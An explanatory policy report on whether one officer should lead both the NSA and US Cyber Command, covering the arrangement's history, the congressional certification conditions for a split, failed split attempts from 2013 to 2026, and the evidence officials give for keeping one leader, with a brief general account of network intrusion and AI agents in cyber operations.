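# Should One Officer Lead Both the NSA and US Cyber Command? The Dual-Hat Debate and Offensive AI

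## Two organizations under one officer

The National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command are two parts of the US Department of Defense that share a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. NSA gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Cyber Command is a military command that defends the department's networks and attacks adversaries' networks. Since May 2010, one four-star officer has led both, an arrangement officials call the "dual-hat". Giving each organization its own leader is called a split. Congress has argued over the issue from the start, according to *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026), a report by its nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

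Gen. Joshua Rudd, a former Delta Force commander, leads both organizations. The Senate confirmed him on March 10, 2026, by 71 votes to 29, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, nearly a year after President Trump fired Gen. Timothy Haugh. Rudd took over later that month and still held both jobs in late November. He has a third title because NSA's director is also chief of the Central Security Service, which ties NSA to the code-making and code-breaking units of the armed services.

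### What NSA does, and for whom

NSA's field is cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. Its codebreaking side produces signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications or entering computer systems. NSA says the customers for this intelligence are policymakers and military forces. *National Security Agency/Central Security Service (NSA/CSS)* (2010), the Department of Defense directive that sets out the agency's duties, bars other parts of the department from signals intelligence work unless the defense secretary or NSA's director directs or delegates it, apart from a few exceptions in older intelligence rules.

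The director is also responsible for securing "national security systems", roughly the government systems that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. NSA sets minimum standards for the cryptographic equipment in these systems and assesses how well the systems would withstand an intruder. It also produces the codes that secure US weapons.

NSA is also a "combat support agency," so part of its job is to help troops in the field. According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency sends analysts, linguists and engineers to hostile areas. It therefore served both policymakers and military commanders long before Cyber Command existed. A president's advisers may want to follow a foreign government's intentions over many years, while a field commander may want to know where an enemy unit is tonight.

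The NSA director answers to the secretary of defense through the under secretary for intelligence. The Congressional Research Service (2020) described the same chain a decade after the directive. But NSA also belongs to the intelligence community. The Director of National Intelligence, who is outside the Pentagon, oversees that group of agencies, sets NSA's priorities for national intelligence, and determines the budget for that part of its work.

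The balance between NSA's customers may be shifting. In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, the journalist Matishak (2026) reported from unnamed sources that Rudd was replacing the agency's directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, with a 30-day deadline. The reported purpose was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Matishak wrote that it was unclear how the change would affect NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

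### What Cyber Command does, and for whom

Cyber Command is a combatant command, one of the headquarters through which the president and the defense secretary direct military operations. Most combatant commands are responsible for a region, but Cyber Command is responsible for a type of warfare. Under the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, its task is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate military cyberspace planning and operations". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) divides this task into four missions: defending critical infrastructure and elections against hostile cyber activity, defending the Pentagon's own networks, supplying cyber options to the other combatant commands, and working with allies.

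Cyber Command's commander must be a four-star general or admiral. He reports directly to the defense secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence is not in that chain of command. A civilian official, the Principal Cyber Advisor, supervises the command's organization, budget and readiness but has no authority over its operations. When Rudd acts as NSA director, by contrast, he works under the intelligence under secretary.

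The people who carry out the operations belong to the Cyber Mission Force. The Congressional Research Service gives its size as 133 teams and around 6,200 people when it reached full capacity in 2018, with up to 14 more teams authorized in 2022. U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* has a lower figure for 2018, about 5,000, and treats 6,200 as the force's original size. The larger number may well be the planned strength and the smaller one the people actually in their seats. There are four kinds of team:

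- Cyber National Mission Teams watch foreign adversaries, block their attacks and work against them in their own networks.
- Cyber Combat Mission Teams carry out operations for the other combatant commands.
- Cyber Protection Teams defend the Pentagon's networks and prepare cyber forces for combat.
- Cyber Support Teams supply analysis and planning to the national and combat teams.

The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train these people and assign them to Cyber Command. Each service's teams support particular military commands. According to Cyber Command's history, Army teams support Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and Navy teams support Indo-Pacific Command. In June 2026, a commission convened by two Washington think tanks proposed a new military service, with about 20,000 active-duty members, to take over the recruiting and training.

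For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. The government does not publish NSA's full budget, so outsiders cannot compare the two organizations' budgets from public figures.

### Why one officer got both jobs

The dual-hat arrangement grew out of an earlier one. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld divided the military's cyber work between two task forces under Strategic Command, which is better known for nuclear weapons. Joint Task Force–Global Network Operations defended networks, and Joint Functional Component Command–Network Warfare planned attacks. The 2010 directive on NSA lists command of the network warfare component among the director's duties, so NSA's head was already running the military's offensive cyber planning before Cyber Command opened.

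On June 23, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the two task forces merged into a new command, still under Strategic Command. In his memo, he named Fort Meade as the preferred location. Gen. Keith Alexander, who had led NSA since 2005, became the first commander on May 21, 2010, and received his fourth star with the job.

The practical reason for the choice was that Cyber Command depended on NSA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the command began with people, equipment and other resources on loan from NSA. To get into foreign networks, it needed skilled intruders, working software tools and, above all, existing access, all of which NSA had spent years acquiring for spying. Putting the command next door and under the same officer let it draw on these without negotiating for each one with the head of another agency.

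Alexander's testimony reflects both the closeness of the two organizations and some unease about it. At his confirmation hearing in April 2010, he told senators that there would be significant synergy with NSA but that each organization would keep a separate and distinct mission, according to Route Fifty's *Pick to lead cyber command lays out battle plans* (2010). A year later, Alexander (2011) reported to the House that the command had gone from initial to full operating capability in five months instead of the planned twelve, and had moved the network-defense work to Fort Meade. He was assessing his own command, but such speed would be hard to explain if the staff had started from scratch.

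Gates's memo provided for splitting the two jobs if the NSA directorship fell vacant. The deputy commander would lead Cyber Command and NSA's deputy director would run NSA until a new officer filled the post. But after Haugh's dismissal in April 2025, Cyber Command's deputy, Lt. Gen. William Hartman, was acting head of both organizations for almost a year.

In 2016, Congress authorized Cyber Command's promotion to a full combatant command, and it left Strategic Command's control in May 2018. The authorizing statute sets the commander's rank and requires Senate consent, but it does not require the commander to also lead NSA. The dual-hat arrangement exists by decision of presidents and defense secretaries, more than one of whom has looked for a way to end it.

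### One foothold, two uses

Spies and attackers break into networks in much the same way. They map the target and look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an intruder can use. The most valuable kind is a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix because the product's maker does not yet know about it. The intruders use the flaw to run their own code on one machine. From there they gather passwords, give themselves wider permissions, move to the machines that matter and leave a hidden way back in. This working, hidden foothold in someone else's network is called an access.

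Access to a network can be used for collection, which means entering or watching the network to learn from it without disturbing it, or for an effects operation, which disrupts, degrades or destroys a system or its data. (The 2010 directive uses the older terms "computer network exploitation" and "computer network attack".) An intruder with an administrator's permissions on a server can copy its files or erase them, and until the final command the two operations may look identical to the victim and often to the intruder's colleagues.

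The overlap has limits. Access to a power company's email server lets an intruder read the mail but not open a circuit breaker. An attack on machinery may require access to a different part of the network, a tool built for that equipment and a long study of how the plant runs. Most of that study is intelligence collection, which is one reason military planners rely on intelligence agencies.

When the two uses compete, it is because attacks get noticed. Collection can go undetected for years, but when a system fails, its owners look for the cause. They may find the foothold, the flaw behind it and the intruder's software, which they can then search for in every other network they run. Intelligence gain/loss is the judgment of whether an attack is worth the intelligence that will be lost as a result. Suppose NSA reads a foreign army's orders through a server at the army's headquarters, and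 Cyber Command could use the same server to shut the headquarters down for a day. The attack would cause a day of confusion, but NSA would lose every order it would have read in the following months.

Deconfliction identifies when two units are operating in the same place and checks that one's operation does not expose or spoil the other's. The 2010 directive gave NSA's director a formal part in it, as executive secretary of a process for attack and exploitation activities that the Defense Department, the Justice Department and intelligence agencies had agreed on. If deconfliction finds a clash, a gain/loss judgment determines which operation gives way. Under the dual-hat, any disagreement that the two staffs cannot settle goes to one officer.

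AI agents can now do much of the work in these steps. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Given a network and a goal, it can scan the machines, read the results, pick a flaw to try and, if that fails, pick another. The agents of most interest to NSA and Cyber Command run on frontier AI, the most capable general models available at a given time. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) quotes budget documents in which Cyber Command justifies its AI spending on the grounds that operators need to sort data and answer threats faster than people can on their own.

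### Title 10 and Title 50

Arguments about the dual-hat often refer to two parts of the US Code, the collected federal statutes. Title 10 governs the armed forces. Title 50 covers war and national defense and contains much of the law on intelligence activities. In Washington shorthand, an attack by Cyber Command is a "Title 10" operation and collection by NSA is a "Title 50" one, though this is a simplification because NSA is a Pentagon agency and its own directive draws on both titles. Two operators could type the same commands into the same foreign server under different titles, depending on who gave the order and for what purpose. An officer who leads both organizations can direct both kinds of operation on the same day.

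Title 50 also regulates covert action, activity meant to influence events abroad while hiding the US role. Such action requires a presidential finding, in writing unless the matter is too urgent, and notice to the intelligence committees of Congress. "Traditional military activities" are exempt. For years it was unclear whether secret military cyber operations qualified. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 resolved the question by counting clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Cyber Command can therefore disrupt a foreign network in secret without a covert-action finding, though it still needs approval under the military's own rules.

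## Attempts to end the arrangement, 2013 to 2026

Presidents and defense secretaries set up the dual-hat without a statute, so at first they could have ended it the same way. Since December 2016, Congress has set conditions that must be met before they can end it. Officials under Presidents Obama and Trump pushed for a split, but none got as far as appointing two leaders.

### The review group of 2013

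In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had taken from the agency. They described surveillance programs that reached Americans' phone records. Obama then appointed five outsiders to review the agency's work: Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief; Michael Morell, who had recently retired as deputy director of the CIA; and three law professors. Their December 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, recommended that different people lead NSA and Cyber Command because NSA should be a foreign intelligence agency and the command a military one. It also recommended that the Senate confirm NSA's director and that Obama consider a civilian for the job.

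The White House rejected the split before it published the report. Officials said that two leaders would need elaborate procedures to coordinate their work, and that the organizations might build the same capabilities twice. Cyber Command was three years old and still depended on NSA. The decision also ruled out a civilian NSA director, since only a military officer can lead Cyber Command. Adm. Michael Rogers took over both jobs from Alexander in the spring of 2014.

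In *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Di Pane (2019) described the Obama administration's interest in a split as largely a political response to the Snowden leaks. The timing only partly supports this view. Obama kept the dual-hat when anger over the leaks was at its height and endorsed a split three years later, when his main argument was that Cyber Command had matured.

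### Obama's change of mind in 2016

By 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter and the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, both wanted separate leaders. Sen. John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, vowed to stop them. He had leverage because any new commander would have to come before that committee. Di Pane recounted that McCain objected to splitting the organizations "prematurely". The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quoted Rogers, who held both jobs, as saying that "the right answer in the long term is to separate the two", but he too warned that moving too early could slow cyber operations.

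Congress sided with McCain and used the fiscal 2017 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, to create a test that any split would have to meet. Obama signed the act on December 23, 2016, four weeks before leaving office. In his signing statement, reported by ExecutiveGov, he criticized the "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens and conditions" on ending the arrangement. He argued that the dual-hat had suited a "fledgling" Cyber Command, but that the command had since matured and each organization now needed its own leader.

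The statement had no legal force, and the act it accompanied made a split harder. In 2017 the first Trump administration ordered Cyber Command's promotion to a full combatant command, but said only that the defense secretary was examining a possible end to the dual-hat.

### The certification test

Section 1642 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017* (2016) bars the defense secretary from ending the dual-hat alone. The secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, must first jointly assess how heavily military and intelligence work depends on the arrangement. They must then jointly certify to committees of Congress that a list of conditions has been met and that a split will not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness.

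Congress tightened the list in the fiscal 2020 act, mostly by demanding more evidence that Cyber Command can manage without NSA. In paraphrase, the conditions are now these:

- Cyber Command and NSA each have operational infrastructure that is sufficient for their own missions.
- Command and control systems and processes are in place for planning, deconflicting and carrying out both military cyber operations and national intelligence operations.
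- The tools, weapons and accesses available for military cyber operations are good enough to achieve the required effects, and Cyber Command can acquire or develop them itself.
- Capabilities exist for collecting intelligence and for "operational preparation of the environment", which means getting into and studying a network ahead of a possible attack.
- Capabilities exist for training cyber personnel, testing cyber tools and rehearsing missions.
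- The Cyber Mission Force has reached full operational capability and has shown that it can disrupt adversaries' cyber activity, defend the Pentagon's networks and support other combatant commands.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 also has a section 1642, but that one concerns operations against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

Cyber Command met part of the last condition on May 17, 2018, when, by Di Pane's account, it filled all its teams. The members were not necessarily ready, and senators still worried the next year about a shortage of people with cyber skills. The condition on tools and accesses looks harder to meet. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who succeeded Rogers in both jobs in 2018, told Congress in 2019 that NSA's expertise, technical capabilities and accesses were "crucial to USCYBERCOM's success". A defense secretary who wanted a split would have to certify that Cyber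 Command could get these for itself.

The wording also favors Cyber Command, because the final judgment about risk covers only that organization's military effectiveness. A secretary who believed that a split would improve NSA's intelligence but considerably weaken Cyber Command could not certify it, however large the gain to NSA.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordinarily advises the president and the defense secretary and commands no forces, but can stop a split by declining to sign.

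### The last weeks of Trump's first term

In December 2020, with Trump about to leave office, a handful of political appointees at the Pentagon tried to separate the leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command. The group included Ezra Cohen, according to *New leadership picks for Cyber Command, NSA coming soon*, from the cybersecurity news site The Record. Military leaders rebuffed them, and the appointees could not lawfully go ahead without certification from Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

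This is the only known case in which officials came close to carrying out a split while the test was in force. They had a few weeks to complete a joint assessment and make a finding on each condition. Even a chairman sympathetic to the split would have had trouble producing an honest assessment by inauguration day.

### The 2022 study

The Biden administration took up the question more slowly. In 2022 the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence sponsored a joint study of the arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service, Haugh later told Congress that the study found protecting the country would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. The two sponsors and the Joint Chiefs chairman then decided to keep the dual-hat. Haugh added that the Pentagon had since turned to making the arrangement "enduring and sustainable", so it was no longer treating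 the dual-hat as a step toward a split.

Nakasone, who led both organizations while the study was under way, also described its findings as "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". So the public knows the study mainly through two generals who held the double job. Their summaries may be accurate, and the study's sponsors included the Director of National Intelligence, who had reason to object if Cyber Command was draining NSA. But outsiders cannot check which drawbacks the study counted or how it weighed them. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could order a study independent of the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office.

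In section 1556 of the fiscal 2023 act, Congress also required the defense secretary to brief the defense committees every year on the command relationship between the two organizations and on their operations.

### The second Trump administration

Trump's return revived the idea of a split, and in December 2024 advisers to his transition team were working on a proposal. Project 2025, the policy blueprint that conservative groups had prepared for a second Trump term, also called for one. The Heritage Foundation organized that project, although its analyst had concluded five years earlier that the logical course was to keep the dual-hat for the time being. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, promised to end the "debate" but did not commit to an outcome.

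On April 3, 2025, Trump had Hegseth fire Haugh, along with Wendy Noble, NSA's civilian deputy director. The administration gave no public reason. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit. The vacancy made a split easier because no sitting general would have to give up a job. Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* cited experts who expected the firing to open the way for one. Cohen celebrated the dismissals and said it was time to end the dual-hat. Within days, several Democratic senators wrote to Trump to warn against "premature termination" of the arrangement.

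By May the administration planned to name a new NSA deputy director and then examine the dual-hat, military, civilian and congressional sources told The Record. If it kept the arrangement, it would nominate one officer for both jobs. If not, NSA could get its first civilian director, and the Cyber Command post might drop from four stars to three. Hegseth had just ordered a cut of at least 20 percent in the number of four-star officers, which made a three-star post attractive.

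This plan called for a three-star commander, which would have required changing the U.S. Code, since it sets the rank at four stars. The certification test was a larger legal obstacle because the new Joint Chiefs chairman, Gen. Dan Caine, had already written that the dual-hat let both organizations "fulfill their missions better than each could do alone". He would have had to reverse that view in public to sign a certification.

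### The decision of 2025

In September 2025, The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan* reported that the administration had given up on a split. Its anonymous sources, two people familiar with the matter and one serving official, said that Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser, had each come to the same conclusion. These officials believed that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and fully reassembling the organizations another three.

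Nobody has published the reasoning behind those numbers, so they are evidence only of what senior officials believed, or of what people around them said they believed. The White House could nominate a second leader quickly, but the numbers are plausible if they refer to the whole job of separating shared staff, networks and tools. They also explain much of the decision. Work begun in the fall of 2025 might have run until the fall of 2028, and the rebuilding that followed might have lasted until 2031. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his administration would have borne most of the disruption and left any benefit to its successor.

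A second reason, according to The Record, was that the administration was pleased with Hartman's work as acting head. Hartman favored the dual-hat arrangement and had told senators in April that it let an acting chief move quickly.

No presidential memo recorded the decision. Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee in June that the Pentagon was keeping the status quo but would "reserve the right to review" it, and a White House official told The Record that nobody had made a long-term decision. The sources cautioned that the administration could change course. They also described Hartman as Trump's choice to lead both organizations permanently, but in December Trump nominated Rudd.

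Members of both parties welcomed the news. Rep. Don Bacon of Nebraska, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber issues, called it a "wise decision". Sen. Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed out that Congress had repeatedly insisted on clear criteria before any separation.

### What Congress added in 2025 and 2026

Some legislators had already moved to make the decision harder to undo. On July 31, 2025, Sen. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, Bacon's Republican counterpart in the Senate, introduced a bill, *To prohibit the availability of funds to modify authorities of the Commander* (2025). A provision with the same aim became section 1508 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The section bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish the responsibilities,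 authorities, or organizational oversight" of Cyber Command's commander.

The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reported that this language "effectively preserves" the dual-hat, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) reported that it "appears to" do so. The more cautious reading seems right, because the passage both articles quote protects the commander and does not mention NSA's director. The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that the directorship is a separate office, and that taking it away leaves all of the commander's powers intact. Opponents would probably reply that the commander would lose oversight of an organization the command depends on, and that Congress plainly had this in mind.

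The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the ban applies "unless specific conditions are met". Rounds's bill was also tied to the money for a particular fiscal year. Bans of that kind normally lapse unless Congress renews them, and fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026. The certification test is the stronger barrier because it has no expiry date and refers directly to the dual-hat.

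The Senate and House armed services committees both reported their fiscal 2027 bills on June 15, 2026, and Congress was still working on the legislation in early December. The Senate committee's summary of its bill uses the term "dual-hatted" to describe a proposed under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, who would hold a second post. That proposal is separate from the question of who leads NSA and Cyber Command.

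### Rudd takes both jobs

Trump formally nominated Rudd for both positions on the day of the signing. At the confirmation hearings in January 2026, senators asked about a split. Rudd promised to be "objective" about the question and to reassess it regularly, but also praised the "unity of effort" under the current setup (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*, 2026). Rudd had used both organizations' work as a commander in the Pacific but had no direct experience in cyber operations.

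The Senate's vote in March did not commit Rudd, Hegseth or Trump to keeping the two jobs together. The most recent change at Fort Meade is Rudd's reorganization of NSA. The agency's new mission centers are due to be fully operational by January 2027, according to Matishak.

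## The case for one leader

Adm. Michael Rogers, who led both organizations until 2018, thought they should eventually separate. The four officers who have held the two jobs since then have all defended the dual-hat before Congress. They start from the fact that NSA and Cyber Command work in the same foreign networks. Rudd (2026), in *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the two share "a single, overlapping, and inseparable operating environment". He also wrote that a split would not change the duties of either job. It would change who decides when their operations conflict, and most of the case for one leader concerns that decision.

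### One decision instead of a negotiation

In the earlier example of a server at a foreign army's headquarters, NSA reads the army's orders through the server, and Cyber Command wants to use it to shut the headquarters down. Under the dual-hat arrangement, both staffs put their case to the same officer. The command's planners estimate how useful a day of confusion there would be. NSA's analysts explain which orders they would stop reading and how long they would need to find another way in. The officer can approve or refuse the attack, but he can also tell the planners to look for a different server, or hold the attack until NSA has another way in. He is well placed to find such compromises because he knows the secrets of both organizations.

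In *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*, Haugh argued that "perhaps the most critical advantage" of the arrangement is that a "single, fully informed decision maker" who answers for both missions can best protect intelligence while carrying out the government's priorities. Rudd later made a similar argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee: "It is not about one organization winning an argument over the other."

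With two leaders, the staffs would negotiate first. The commander would rely on NSA's account of how valuable the server was, the NSA director would rely on Cyber Command's account of what the attack would achieve, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate. If they could not agree, the dispute would probably reach both the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and if those two disagreed, only the president could settle it. These officials would need briefings on details the staffs already knew, and in the meantime the army might replace the server. Rudd warned that two leaders could need "deconfliction and negotiation" over issues that a single commander now resolves.

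Having one leader saves time by shortening the argument between NSA and Cyber Command, but it does not shorten reviews at the Pentagon or the White House. An effects operation still needs approval under the military's own rules, and Rudd described his part in gain/loss decisions as giving the nation's leaders "informed options".

A shared leader may also prevent some disputes. At his confirmation hearing in July 2023, Haugh told senators that having one leader helps "at the beginning of planning", as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM Says They Should Keep*. Planners who learn early that NSA relies on a server can design the operation around it, rather than having to choose at the last minute between canceling the attack and accepting the loss.

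### Moving people, tools and accesses

The second advantage is that one leader can more easily share resources between the two organizations. Haugh wrote that NSA and Cyber Command pass accesses to each other. A separate NSA director might reasonably want something in return for handing over an access. An officer who leads both organizations gives up only the intelligence it provides, which he has to weigh anyway.

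A single leader can also put people from both organizations on one team. In 2022 Cyber Command and NSA set up a combined China Outcomes Group to direct their work against China. According to *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (Nakasone, 2023), the group aligns parts of the two organizations to improve intelligence, strengthen network defense and make operations more effective. Two leaders could agree to create such a group, but either could later withdraw staff to meet another demand.

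The leader has less freedom than the head of a company with two divisions. Congress gives each organization money for particular purposes, and Haugh and Rudd both promised to spend it only for those purposes. Cyber Command requests signals intelligence from NSA through the standard process, and written agreements cover the support each organization gives the other. Haugh denied that NSA's budget and staff subsidize the command.

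The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing held six days after Trump fired Haugh. Hartman, by then acting head of both organizations, told the senators that the dual-hat gives him speed and also "forces leaders across the organization to collaborate". Under the dual-hat, a manager who withholds a tool or a warning from the other organization knows that the complaint will reach his own boss.

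Haugh expected a split to slow the defense of military networks and defense companies, because NSA and Cyber Command would have to share information with the same partners through separate channels. Caine wrote that having one leader makes it easier to deal with allies whose own signals intelligence and cyber operations are "fully integrated" under one head. He did not name the allies, so it is hard to judge how many work this way. The Pentagon has also had one officer lead two organizations elsewhere. In 2023 the head of Cyber Command's network-defense headquarters was also director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides much of the department's communications.

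### Defending elections since 2018

Supporters' best-known example is the defense of US elections. According to Nakasone, foreign attempts at cyber interference escalated in 2016 and have continued in every election since. NSA and Cyber Command formed a joint team, the Russia Small Group, for the 2018 midterms, and Haugh was one of its leaders. For 2020 they formed an Election Security Group, and Haugh led Cyber Command's side of it. They staffed the group together again in 2022, when he was the command's deputy commander.

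Rudd described the approach behind this work, which the Pentagon calls "defend forward", as a chain of three tasks. The first is to search foreign networks for an adversary's activity and learn its tools and intentions. The second is to pass the findings to partners who can use them, such as the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and foreign governments. The third is to disrupt the adversary directly, when the operators have authority for it. The Election Security Group's job in 2022 was to coordinate cybersecurity, intelligence and operations, which corresponds fairly closely to the three tasks.

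This kind of work supports the argument for one leader. Suppose the group finds a server from which a foreign agency plans to spread false voting information. NSA may want to keep watching it, the FBI may want to warn state officials, and Cyber Command may want to disable it. Each choice affects the others, and the decision matters much less after election day. If a dispute took three weeks to reach the defense secretary, the threat could easily pass before it was resolved.

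Officials have given few details of the operations. In his account of 2018, Haugh named the team and his role in it, but not the networks its operators entered or what they did there. For 2020, The Hill's headline gives the scale: *Cyber Command chief says dozens of cyber operations carried out*. In March 2021 Nakasone told senators that the ability to react quickly in the 2018 and 2020 elections was "empowered by that relationship" between the two organizations, ExecutiveGov reported. In his 2023 statement he wrote that the 2022 midterms went from primaries to certification "without significant foreign malign influence or interference". He also mentioned Iranian activity during those midterms there, so he evidently meant that interference had little effect, not that nobody tried.

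The most detailed public numbers concern "hunt forward" missions, in which Cyber Command sends a team to another country, with its government's cooperation, to look for intruders in its networks. From 2018 to early 2023 the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that works against foreign hackers threatening the United States, deployed teams 40 times to 21 countries, where they worked on 59 networks. The missions led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, put the total at over a hundred deployments to more than 30 countries. Many of these missions had nothing to do with elections. They also depend on the dual-hat less than most operations do, because the host lets the team in without anyone using up an NSA access. A gain/loss question may still arise at the end, since an adversary can learn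 from the published malware that its software has been found.

The dual-hat cannot by itself explain why the defense improved after 2016, because one officer already led both organizations when Russia interfered in that year's presidential election. Other things also changed around 2018. Cyber Command became a full combatant command and filled its teams, Congress clarified the legal status of secret military cyber operations, and Trump issued a memorandum that made offensive operations easier to approve. When Rudd compared the present with 2016, he named the shift to a "proactive" posture and to partnership as the main differences.

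Either side can also cite the joint teams. Haugh was a "co-lead" in 2018, so the two organizations could run an urgent mission with shared leadership at the working level. Critics can take this as a sign that the organizations would manage under separate leaders. Supporters can answer that the co-leads had a common boss who had told both to make it work and could replace either one. The public accounts do not mention any disagreement within the team or how anyone resolved it, which an outsider would need to know to choose between the two readings.

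### What is public of the Biden-era review

The 2022 joint study is the closest thing to a systematic assessment. Gen. Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led it with a steering group of defense and intelligence officials. The report is unpublished, but officials who have described it mention two main findings.

Nakasone wrote that the steering group highlighted successes on elections, on ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and in support of other military commands, and that these successes depend on the alignment of the NSA and Cyber Command. According to Haugh, the group acknowledged past concerns about structure, budgets and oversight but concluded that agreements and processes now in place had "effectively mitigated" them. Those agreements and processes cover who is accountable for what, how one organization repays the other,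 and who checks the work.

The second finding complicates the case for one leader. If written agreements already govern money, accountability and oversight between NSA and Cyber Command, then much of the procedure that two leaders would need exists today, and a split could keep those agreements. Supporters would have to argue that the agreements cover routine business but that their drafters did not foresee the most important cases. This is plausible, since a gain/loss judgment depends on the target and the timing.

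Accounts of the review's conclusion differ. Matishak reported in *One leader for Cyber Command, NSA has ‘substantial benefits,’ report says* in March 2023 that the team had made no policy recommendation, although it leaned heavily toward keeping the dual-hat. Caine wrote two years later that the study recommended keeping and strengthening the arrangement. The team's findings may have become a recommendation when the defense secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the Joint Chiefs chairman adopted them. Neither account is conclusive, because Matishak was reporting on an unpublished document and Caine was using the study to support his own view.

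Haugh, as quoted earlier, attributed to the study the often-repeated judgment that two leaders would be "more costly and less decisive". In Nakasone's 2023 statement, that judgment appears without quotation marks, a few lines after a sentence quoted from the report. It may paraphrase the study's conclusion, or it may have started as Nakasone's own. Nakasone had also met the study group and shared his views with it, so his testimony and the review are not independent evidence.

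The strongest support the review offers is still the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, who speaks for NSA's other customers.

### Who is giving the evidence

Most of the public evidence for the dual-hat comes from people who held both jobs or had been nominated to. Nakasone and Hartman testified while in the role, and Haugh and Rudd testified as nominees. They know the work better than anyone else, but they are also describing the value of their own authority. An officer who has led both organizations also has no experience of leading just one while an equal leads the other.

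The nominees' written answers are also partly the work of institutions. Haugh in 2023 and Rudd in 2026 promised the Senate Armed Services Committee, in almost identical sentences, to comply with "relevant statues", both misspelling "statutes". That passage is about relations with Congress, and their answers on the dual-hat differ more, but the shared wording is a reason to treat their statements as closer to one official position than to separate judgments.

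Where their answers differ, Rudd was more cautious. Asked whether the arrangement should continue, Haugh wrote "Yes". Rudd promised to reassess it and conceded to the Intelligence Committee that a split might let each organization "focus more narrowly on its specific mission set". At his hearing, he called the arrangement "a very effective construct", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. In April 2026, a few weeks after taking over, he wrote that it let him make decisions "at the speed of war". His experience in the job may have convinced him, or he may have been defending his own position.

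Some supporters have never held the post, including Caine, who admitted that the arrangement puts "a burden on one leader". Rounds told the April 2025 hearing that the dual-hat was "as important today as it has ever been", citing Chinese intrusions over the previous two years. He also saw the calm after Haugh's dismissal as evidence for the dual-hat, because the two organizations had stayed closely integrated. The same event could support the opposite conclusion, since one dismissal had left both without a confirmed leader.

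Opposition to a split was just as firm in the House. In May 2025 Bacon said that the arrangement "proves its value to our national security every minute of every day", and that Pentagon leaders who wanted a split had no allies on the armed services committees. Rep. Ro Khanna of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed, according to DefenseScoop's *Members of Congress vow not to split Cyber Command, NSA*. Warner, by contrast, stressed the conditions Congress had set for a separation when the administration shelved its plan that September. That is more an argument against a hasty split than for keeping one leader permanently. His view carries some weight because his committee oversees NSA, while Rounds, Bacon and Khanna sit on the committees that oversee the military.

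These legislators hear information in closed sessions that the public does not. Rounds mentioned one such session with Hartman. But much of what they hear on this subject comes from the same few commanders.

### A shared leader or a shared campus?

Critics can accept that NSA and Cyber Command work together quickly but doubt that sharing a leader is the reason. The two share a campus at Fort Meade, and the command began with people and equipment on loan from NSA. Hartman said he had spent most of the previous 15 years there. Officers who have worked in the same buildings and know whom to call can settle many things in an afternoon regardless of who leads them, and a split would not require anyone to move.

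Hartman's testimony also points to another cause. Asked about National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, the first-term Trump directive on approving offensive cyber operations, he said it had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold". That was the only figure anyone gave at the hearing for an improvement in the pace of operations, and he attributed it to the memorandum. Hartman used the words "speed and agility" to describe the effect of both the memorandum and the dual hat. Rounds then combined the two, telling the public that this was what happens "when you do the dual hat" and can also decide quickly. If both help, nobody has published a way to tell how much each contributes.

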